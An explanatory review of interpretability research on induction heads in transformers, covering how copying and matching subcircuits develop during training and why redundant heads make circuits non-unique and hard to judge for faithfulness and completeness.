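A more common way to study training is to save checkpoints and apply a progress measure to each. For example, an experimenter can give the induction head perfect attention at each checkpoint and use the resulting loss to measure how well the network had learned to copy by then. This resembles clamping, except that the network trained without the perfect attention.

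Singh and colleagues compared the two methods. The progress measures correctly showed that copying developed before the larger group of computations that remains when only previous-token attention is supplied. But both measures stayed flat and then changed suddenly, so a researcher with only these curves could not have told that copying is a single part that develops smoothly and that the larger group contains interacting parts.

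The single-number example shows why. In ordinary training, *a* grows at a rate proportional to *b* times *c*. While both are 0.01, *a* grows ten thousand times more slowly than it would if both were 1, and at time 90 it is only 0.1. Inserting perfect values of *b* and *c* into that checkpoint gives a product of 0.1, so *a* looks hard to learn. With *b* and *c* clamped from the start, *a* passes 0.5 before time 1. A clamped run measures how quickly a part can develop once the others are good, rather than how far it developed while they were still poor, as a checkpoint does.

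Clamping supplies the missing parts, but it also makes training easier in other ways. In an ordinary network, the induction head has to learn to separate each label from the image recorded at the same position. The two-pass clamp never mixes the two, which largely removes this problem. The copying clamp rules out the three labels that are not in the sequence, so the model doesn't have to learn which labels are possible.

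Because these simplifications make the task easier, a plateau that remains is good evidence that the remaining parts interact, as Singh and colleagues point out. A smooth curve is less conclusive, because the easier task could have removed an interaction that exists in ordinary training. The matching-only run combines both simplifications, so its nearly exponential curve is weaker evidence that matching is a single part. The cleaner input may also partly explain why the drop is shorter when the previous-token head is supplied.

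Clamping also takes about three times as much computation per step as a progress measure, and it requires new training runs rather than saved checkpoints. This hardly matters for a model that trains in seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. For a large language model, the amount of extra computation would depend on whether the isolated subcircuits learn quickly enough to keep the runs short.

### What extra heads do during training

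After training, head 3 can do almost the whole image-labelling task without the other seven induction heads. To test whether the others were needed during training, Singh and colleagues retrained the model from the same random starting point with only one second-layer head active throughout, and repeated this for each of the eight heads. Every head learned the task almost perfectly, but the loss dropped later than in the full model. The model therefore needs only one induction head to learn this task, though having several speeds up learning.

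In the finished full model, head 5, one of the weak heads, is right only 65% of the time on its own, but it becomes nearly perfect when trained alone. Its weakness in the full model is therefore not a limit on what it can learn. Presumably the stronger heads reduced the loss so far that training had little left to improve in head 5.

The remaining head compensates by learning different weights when the other heads are absent throughout training, whereas a backup head responds to an ablation with its weights unchanged. A head that can compensate for absent heads during training may therefore be unable to compensate when the same heads are ablated in a finished model.

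Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone, and it was the first to form and the strongest in the full model. Singh and colleagues compare this to a race to reduce the loss, in which the fastest head takes on most of the task. Across 40 heads from five random starting points, those that learned faster alone tended to become stronger in the full model, but this correlation was weaker than the one between a head's attention and its accuracy. Head 1 was a clear exception, as it was the second to form and the second strongest in the full model but the third slowest when trained alone. Perhaps head 3's presence made it easier for head 1 to learn.

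Training with head 3 and one other head partly supported the idea that heads help each other. Whichever of the other seven heads was used, the loss curve came close to that of the full eight-head model, so most of the gain in speed seems to come from adding a second head. But the order in which the pairs learned did not match the order in which the heads formed in the full model. The researchers suspect that interactions among three or more heads explain the mismatch.

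### Whether later heads correct earlier errors

Once the first head has formed, its errors account for much of the remaining loss, so later heads might specialise in correcting them. Singh and colleagues call this the "residual heads" hypothesis, and their evidence for it is mixed. In the tests on the finished model, the weaker heads did no better than usual on head 3's errors, but they did seem to divide the copying of labels. With perfect attention, head 3 got 58 of the 78,400 sequences wrong. Head 1 did well on these, but head 7 got 26 of them right (45%, compared with 71% overall). The researchers also count the mismatched order in the pair experiments as evidence against the hypothesis.

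The evidence in favour thus concerns copying rather than matching, and mostly comes from one or two heads. Even for copying, the heads may have become good at different labels by chance. A better test might be to clamp head 3 so that it miscopies one chosen label throughout training, and check whether the other heads become especially good at that label.

### The same second layer in two strategies

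The three subcircuits can also develop for purposes other than induction. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a similar two-layer model on 12,800 classes of characters, each with its own permanent label. The context always contained an example from the same class as the final image, so the model could either copy the label from the context or remember it.

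Induction appeared first and later faded as a hybrid strategy replaced it. In the hybrid, the model remembers which label belongs to the final image but produces it by copying that label from the context. The researchers tracked the change by swapping the two labels in the context. A model that relies on induction then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on the hybrid gives the label from training. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted from induction to the hybrid.

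To find out which part of the network had changed, Singh and colleagues combined the second layer from the end of training with the first layer from each earlier checkpoint. For checkpoints after the initial drop in loss, the combined network behaved almost exactly as the original had at that stage, including when the original used induction. When they instead fixed the first layer at one checkpoint while the second layer went on changing, the network's behaviour did not change. The switch in strategy therefore happened almost entirely in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one.

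In the terms of the earlier experiments, the network lost subcircuit A but kept the second-layer weights for matching and copying. The former induction heads remained, but they now found labels by memory. A head's function thus depends on its input from earlier layers as well as its own weights.

Singh and colleagues also argue that induction could not have formed quickly in this model without the slow growth of the hybrid strategy, because the two strategies need the same second layer. This fits the toy model, where if one factor of a product grows because it is useful for something else, there is a shorter plateau before the others grow.

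### Changing the data of real language models

Experiments on language models suggest that the sudden drop does not require a sudden change in the training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training sample affected a chosen head. They used influence functions, which approximate how a model would change if one sample counted for slightly more. They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, either removing or repeating the most influential samples, which made up at most about 10% of the data they examined. Removing these samples delayed the formation of the target induction head, and repeating them sped it up. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect.

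The most influential samples were often highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX source and strings of meaningless repeated characters. They occurred evenly throughout the period Chen and colleagues examined and were no more common around the time the heads formed. In the 14-million-parameter model, influential samples from well before or after the rise could replace those within it. Induction also continued to develop when the researchers prevented the model from learning from 95% of the samples in the window. A steady signal from the data, combined with parts that depend on one another, would explain this pattern.

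Repeating samples chosen only by their effect on where the head attends promoted induction less than repeating samples chosen by the head's effect on the correct token's logit. The effect on the logit depends on both matching and copying, so this result indirectly supports the claim that copying is a separate part of the learning problem in language models too.

Each intervention targeted one head, but others changed as well. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads' induction scores mostly moved in the same direction, by at most about 0.1. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened and others strengthened. One head stopped behaving as an induction head, with its score falling by 0.26.

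Chen and colleagues interpret this as compensation, with the larger model redistributing induction among its heads, but they call the observation preliminary. The scores measure only attention, so they do not establish whether the stronger heads took over the copying that the weaker ones had done. Comparing two model sizes also can't establish that size is the cause. If the interpretation is correct, though, suppressing one induction head in a larger model may simply lead training to build the same function elsewhere.

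### When the heads form in larger models

Xu (2026) tracked Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE through training in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*. In all three models, induction and previous-token heads first appeared within the first 0.3–2.1% of training. Xu counts an induction head as formed at the first checkpoint where its attention ratio passes 50, the same threshold used to count heads in finished models. The threshold for previous-token heads is 100.

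The percentages are rough because the checkpoints are far apart. Pythia 1B's 2.1% corresponds to 6.3 billion tokens, and the previous listed checkpoint is at 1.1 billion. OLMoE already had induction heads at its earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so its 0.4% is an upper bound. The percentages also depend on the total length of training. OLMo 1B had induction heads by 23 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of its training but would be nearly 8% of Pythia's.

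Xu timed the heads more finely in the 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's architecture, recording when each head's output began to vary in many directions across test sequences, a sign that it had started to respond to their content. All five induction heads reached this point between steps 800 and 1,000. The nine previous-token heads reached it between steps 800 and 4,600, at step 1,556 on average. Some previous-token heads specialised only after the induction heads had formed, so they can't have been necessary for the induction heads to form. They may add redundancy or serve other purposes.

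These timings do not separate the three subcircuits, because they do not measure whether a head copies the token it finds. They do show that the function can appear early without staying in the same heads. In the three larger models, about two-thirds of the final induction heads were already present early on, but many other early ones later lost the pattern. Xu found that only 29–33% of the heads in the early or final set were in both. For example, an early set of ten heads and a final set of six with four in common would produce both figures.

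Xu removed groups of the early heads at later stages of training and found that those that had come to attend mainly to the first token no longer contributed to induction. Those that had become duplicate-token heads still contributed, although their attention patterns would not have identified them as induction heads.

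## Judging whether a small circuit describes a model faithfully

In the models Xu followed through training, induction persisted even though most of the heads responsible for it changed. A list of heads from an early checkpoint would have become outdated, but a description of what those heads did might still have been roughly right. Researchers use three standards to judge whether a small circuit describes a model well, and it usually can't meet all three when heads are redundant.

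### Three standards

The usual criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which applied them to the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences with the right name. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers test each one. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(S) the average performance on a task when an experimenter knocks out everything outside a chosen set of components S.

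- Faithfulness: the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: nothing outside the circuit also does the work. To test this, researchers remove the same components K from the model and from the circuit, and check that |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| stays small.
- Minimality: no part of the circuit is idle, so removing any part makes the circuit perform worse.

In the name task, F is the difference between the logits of the right name and the wrong one. F was 3.56 for the whole of GPT-2 small, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, a gap of 13%. But a circuit could be faithful and still leave out backup heads, which contribute little until other heads are missing. Only a test of completeness would show that they had been left out.

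Completeness is expensive to test thoroughly. A circuit of 30 heads has more than a billion subsets, so researchers try a sample of them.

Removing the group of 30 connected heads from GPT-2 small tested only whether induction depends on something in that group. A faithfulness test would keep those 30 heads and remove the other 114.

Definitions of minimality and faithfulness vary. Makou and colleagues define minimality as the share of the model's connections that a circuit keeps, which makes it a matter of degree. They measure faithfulness by the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's.

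### Ten circuits from five heads

Suppose a model has five induction heads and can copy correctly with any three of them, but not with only two. Each of the ten possible sets of three heads is then a faithful circuit. Each is also minimal, because removing a head leaves too few to do the task.

None of the ten circuits is complete. For example, removing head A from both the model and the circuit of heads A, B and C leaves the circuit with two heads and the model with four. The circuit then fails, while the model copies as well as before.

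| Circuit | Number of such circuits | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three heads | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any four heads | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| All five heads | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

The four-head circuits show why a completeness test has to remove groups of heads. A four-head circuit passes a test that removes only one head at a time, because the three remaining heads are enough. It fails when the test removes two, because the circuit then has only two heads while the model still has three.

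On average, two of the ten minimal circuits share only 40% of their combined heads, and no head belongs to all ten. A researcher who found several of these circuits and kept only the heads they all share could end up with none. The number of minimal circuits also grows quickly. If any 10 of 20 heads were enough, there would be 184,756.

*Interpretability in the Wild* avoids part of this conflict with a weaker version of minimality. A head passes if removing it affects performance after some other set of heads has been removed. With two of the five heads missing, each of the other three is essential, so the full set of five counts as both complete and minimal. But the circuit includes heads that the intact model could lose without performing worse, and it is no longer the smallest set that does the task.

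### Different connections, similar accuracy

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subnetworks that both produced the right name every time on the name-completion task, although they shared only 4.1% of their combined parts. Equal accuracy is a fairly coarse measure of similarity, since two subnetworks can give the same answer with very different confidence. The result is still strong evidence against the assumption that a model has only one circuit for a task.

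Makou and colleagues provide the evidence closest to induction. Each of their sequences contains five words, a sixth word to copy, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model has to produce the sixth word. They sorted words into four bands by how often the words occur in the training data, and added a control condition that draws on all four bands. They ran the ACDC search on three fresh sets of sequences for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

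These circuits consist of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so two circuits can contain the same heads and still differ. In the largest model, circuits from two searches using words of the same frequency shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections. Yet circuits found on one set of sequences worked about as well on another, with average accuracy for each model between 99.0% and 101.7% of that on the original set.

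The circuits are interchangeable on average, but they may not fail on the same sequences. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong 78–93% of the time. Average circuit accuracy in these models was 88–96%, so two circuits with unrelated errors would agree about 79–92% of the time. The observed agreement is therefore no evidence that the circuits process individual sequences in the same way.

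Circuits from different frequency bands were also not always interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but those from common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits keeping slightly more connections. They also ran their procedure on small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. It found circuits with different functions in these models, so it can detect a real difference.

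As in the five-head example, keeping only what every circuit shares loses too much. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections found in all five conditions preserved 14% of the circuits' accuracy. Adding the connections found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap, both in this model and in the others above 70 million parameters.

The induction heads were much more stable than their connections. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B that attended from the final position to the answer belonged to the common core, as did every head labelled as an induction head in Pythia-1B. Alternative circuits in these models therefore differ mostly in how information travels between components, and much less in which induction heads take part.

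Makou and colleagues took the core, the connections found in all five conditions, and ran it again with every outgoing connection of its heads and blocks restored. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. A list of heads and blocks can therefore look faithful when the much shorter list of connections is not. Researchers who report a faithful circuit need to say whether they tested the connections or the whole heads and blocks.

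### Consistency, specificity and the choice of unit

A circuit could meet all three standards and still be of little use if it changed between examples, or if every other task depended on it equally. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for both problems in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, name completion, picking out a colour mentioned in the prompt, and science questions.

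They built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, using the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect. The task's circuit then contained every unit that appeared in at least half of these. Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they removed circuits and compared the damage to a task A:

$$\text{gap}_A = \text{drop}_A(\text{A's circuit removed}) - \text{average drop}_A(\text{another task's circuit removed})$$

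Circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks had a high median consistency of 88.6%. But their average specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points, so removing another task's circuit harmed a task almost as much as removing its own. When the circuits were made of individual feed-forward neurons, removing a task's own neurons damaged it far more than removing another task's, but the median consistency was 3.9%.

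These results are limited evidence about attention heads, because feed-forward blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models, and a whole block is likely to serve many tasks. Also, none of the six tasks is plain induction. However, Li and Subramani examined the few heads common to all the tasks in one Llama model and found that these heads had general-purpose roles, which is some evidence that the problem extends to heads.

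The circuits also depended on how the researchers estimated each unit's effect. When two estimation methods were applied to the same task, the resulting circuits overlapped by 23% on average. When one of these methods was applied to two different tasks, the circuits overlapped by 56%. A low overlap between two published circuits may reflect the search methods more than the model.

With a small enough group of units, it is possible to avoid searching altogether and test every subset, as Yavuz did with groups of 12 feed-forward neurons. A subset counted as minimal if copying in its activations from a simpler question changed the model's answer and no smaller subset within it did. In many cases two minimal subsets had no neuron in common:

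| Model | Questions whose answer the full group changed | Questions with two separate minimal subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

This is direct evidence of non-uniqueness, but only for sets of neurons that are enough to overturn an answer. Producing the answer may need many more neurons. The subsets are also minimal only within the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected, and the sample is small. The alternative subsets sometimes overlapped. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz checked four working subsets by letting the model write out its answer, and all four contained the same two neurons.

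The 144 heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many for an equally thorough test. Such a test would be feasible for the five heads with the highest induction scores, which have only 32 subsets.

### Attention to the right token does not show reliance

Finding induction heads by their attention patterns takes much less compute than testing the effect of removing them. However, a head with a high induction score may still write little to the residual stream, or the model may not need it because other heads perform the same function.

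In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) compared how much each head in Llama-2-7b could contribute to copying with how much it attended to the token being copied. To measure the contribution, they ran the model on repeated random tokens, copied one head's output into a run without the repetition, and recorded the rise in the next token's probability. Across heads, this rise had a correlation of 0.63 with attention, so attention accounted for about 40% of the variation.

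In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) asked whether training data that encourages the attention pattern also makes a model depend on it. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text, either alone or with added snippets. Each snippet contained 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens again. One version repeated them in the same order, another reversed them, and a third chose between the two at random each time. The chance of inserting a snippet before a natural example fell steadily from 50% to zero. All models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

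They then removed the head with the highest induction score in each layer. For comparison, they removed an equal number of random heads. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on 19 tasks in which the model infers a simple rule, such as capitalising a word, from ten examples. The change after removing random heads is in brackets.

| Training data | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
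|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| Forward snippets added | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| Reversed snippets added | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| Both kinds added | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

At every size, the model trained only on natural text lost the most. Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets made induction-like attention more common without making it more important to the model, probably because the snippets produced redundant heads.

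The smallest models fit this conclusion best. Among the heads selected for removal, five had a positive induction score in the model trained on both kinds of snippet, compared with three in the natural-text model, yet the natural-text model lost more accuracy. But at 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had more heads with a positive score, 12 against six in the model with forward snippets, and also relied more on the removed heads.

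The effects of random removals also varied, from a loss of 4.2% to a gain of 17.0%. After subtracting these effects, the natural-text model no longer has the largest loss at 0.5 billion parameters. It loses 10.4 points, compared with 14.1 with forward snippets. The rule removed one head from every layer whatever its score, so many of the removed heads were hardly induction heads. In the smallest natural-text model, only 3 of the 12 removed heads had a positive score. The study is therefore better evidence that scores are a poor guide to damage than that natural training data has a general effect.

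### What repeated random tokens leave out

Whether a circuit is faithful or complete also depends on the text used to test it. Repeated random tokens are popular because a model can continue them only by copying each token exactly. For the same reason, they can't reveal heads that copy in some other way.

Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words, such as "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Their test has three steps:

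1. Give the model some random tokens followed by "waxwing". Then repeat the random tokens and record each head's output just before the word is due to return.
2. Insert one head's output at the same place in a text where the earlier tokens were different, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Add "w" to the text and measure whether the probability of "ax" has risen.

When a model copies a word whose first two tokens are "w" and "ax", a head that passes on only the next token should help with "w". A head that also makes "ax" more likely one position later has probably passed on information about the whole word. Feucht and colleagues call these heads concept induction heads, and call the ordinary kind token induction heads. The two groups overlapped little. Concept heads tended to attend to the end of the word, where models usually gather its meaning, while token heads attended to its first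 token. The usual induction score would therefore miss many concept heads.

To test what token heads and concept heads do, researchers removed increasing numbers of each by mean ablation. The model was given a list of ten words and had to complete a second list with translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama-2-7b, removing token heads destroyed the copying of nonsense tokens but had little effect on the tasks that depend on meaning. Removing concept heads did the reverse. The model could still copy English words exactly when either group was removed.

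English copying survives the removal of either group of heads because the model has two redundant methods for it. Without its token heads, the model can presumably copy an English word by its meaning, and without its concept heads, it can copy the word's tokens. A circuit of token heads could therefore be complete for random tokens but incomplete for ordinary words. Feucht and colleagues removed the two groups separately, so their results do not show whether the groups together account for all copying of English words.

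With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it had previously copied exactly, for example writing "many times" instead of "in many cases". Llama-3-8b turned a short Python loop into a one-line expression with the same result. These are individual examples, but they fit the ablation results well.

The separation was less clear in other models. Removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7b also harmed the copying of nonsense tokens, and removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B also impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two routes may not have fully separated because Pythia trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. Pythia may therefore be a poor guide to how separate the routes are in models with more training.

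### Describing the algorithm and predicting an edit

Non-uniqueness arguably matters little if the aim is to understand the algorithm. All ten circuits in the five-head example fit the same description: a head finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. Makou and colleagues found some support for this in Pythia's weights, where heads that attended to the answer had stronger K-composition with previous-token heads in earlier layers than other heads in the same layers did. ACDC may select different connections while the two-step procedure stays the same.

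This defence works only if the description is accurate. In Redwood Research's model, the researchers had chosen the right heads, but their simple account recovered only 35% of the induction heads' benefit because it was wrong about what those heads read. The concept heads raise a similar problem, since "copy the next token" does not describe what they do.

Which heads a circuit includes matters a great deal to anyone who wants to change the model. Someone who knows only the circuit of A, B and C would wrongly expect removing A to stop the copying. They would also regard D and E as irrelevant, although removing both makes every remaining head essential. Someone who knows all five heads, and knows that any three are enough, would predict these results correctly. If some of the heads are backups, even this knowledge won't be sufficient, because the backups' contributions change after the edit.

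An edit can also affect behaviour that the circuit doesn't describe. Li and Subramani found a low specificity gap, which means that removing a circuit for one task would often damage others just as badly, at least when the circuit includes whole feed-forward blocks. An edit can also work on the test text but not on other text. If a developer removed token heads from Llama-2-7b to stop it repeating passages from a prompt, the edit would appear to work in a test on random tokens, but the model could still closely paraphrase ordinary sentences.
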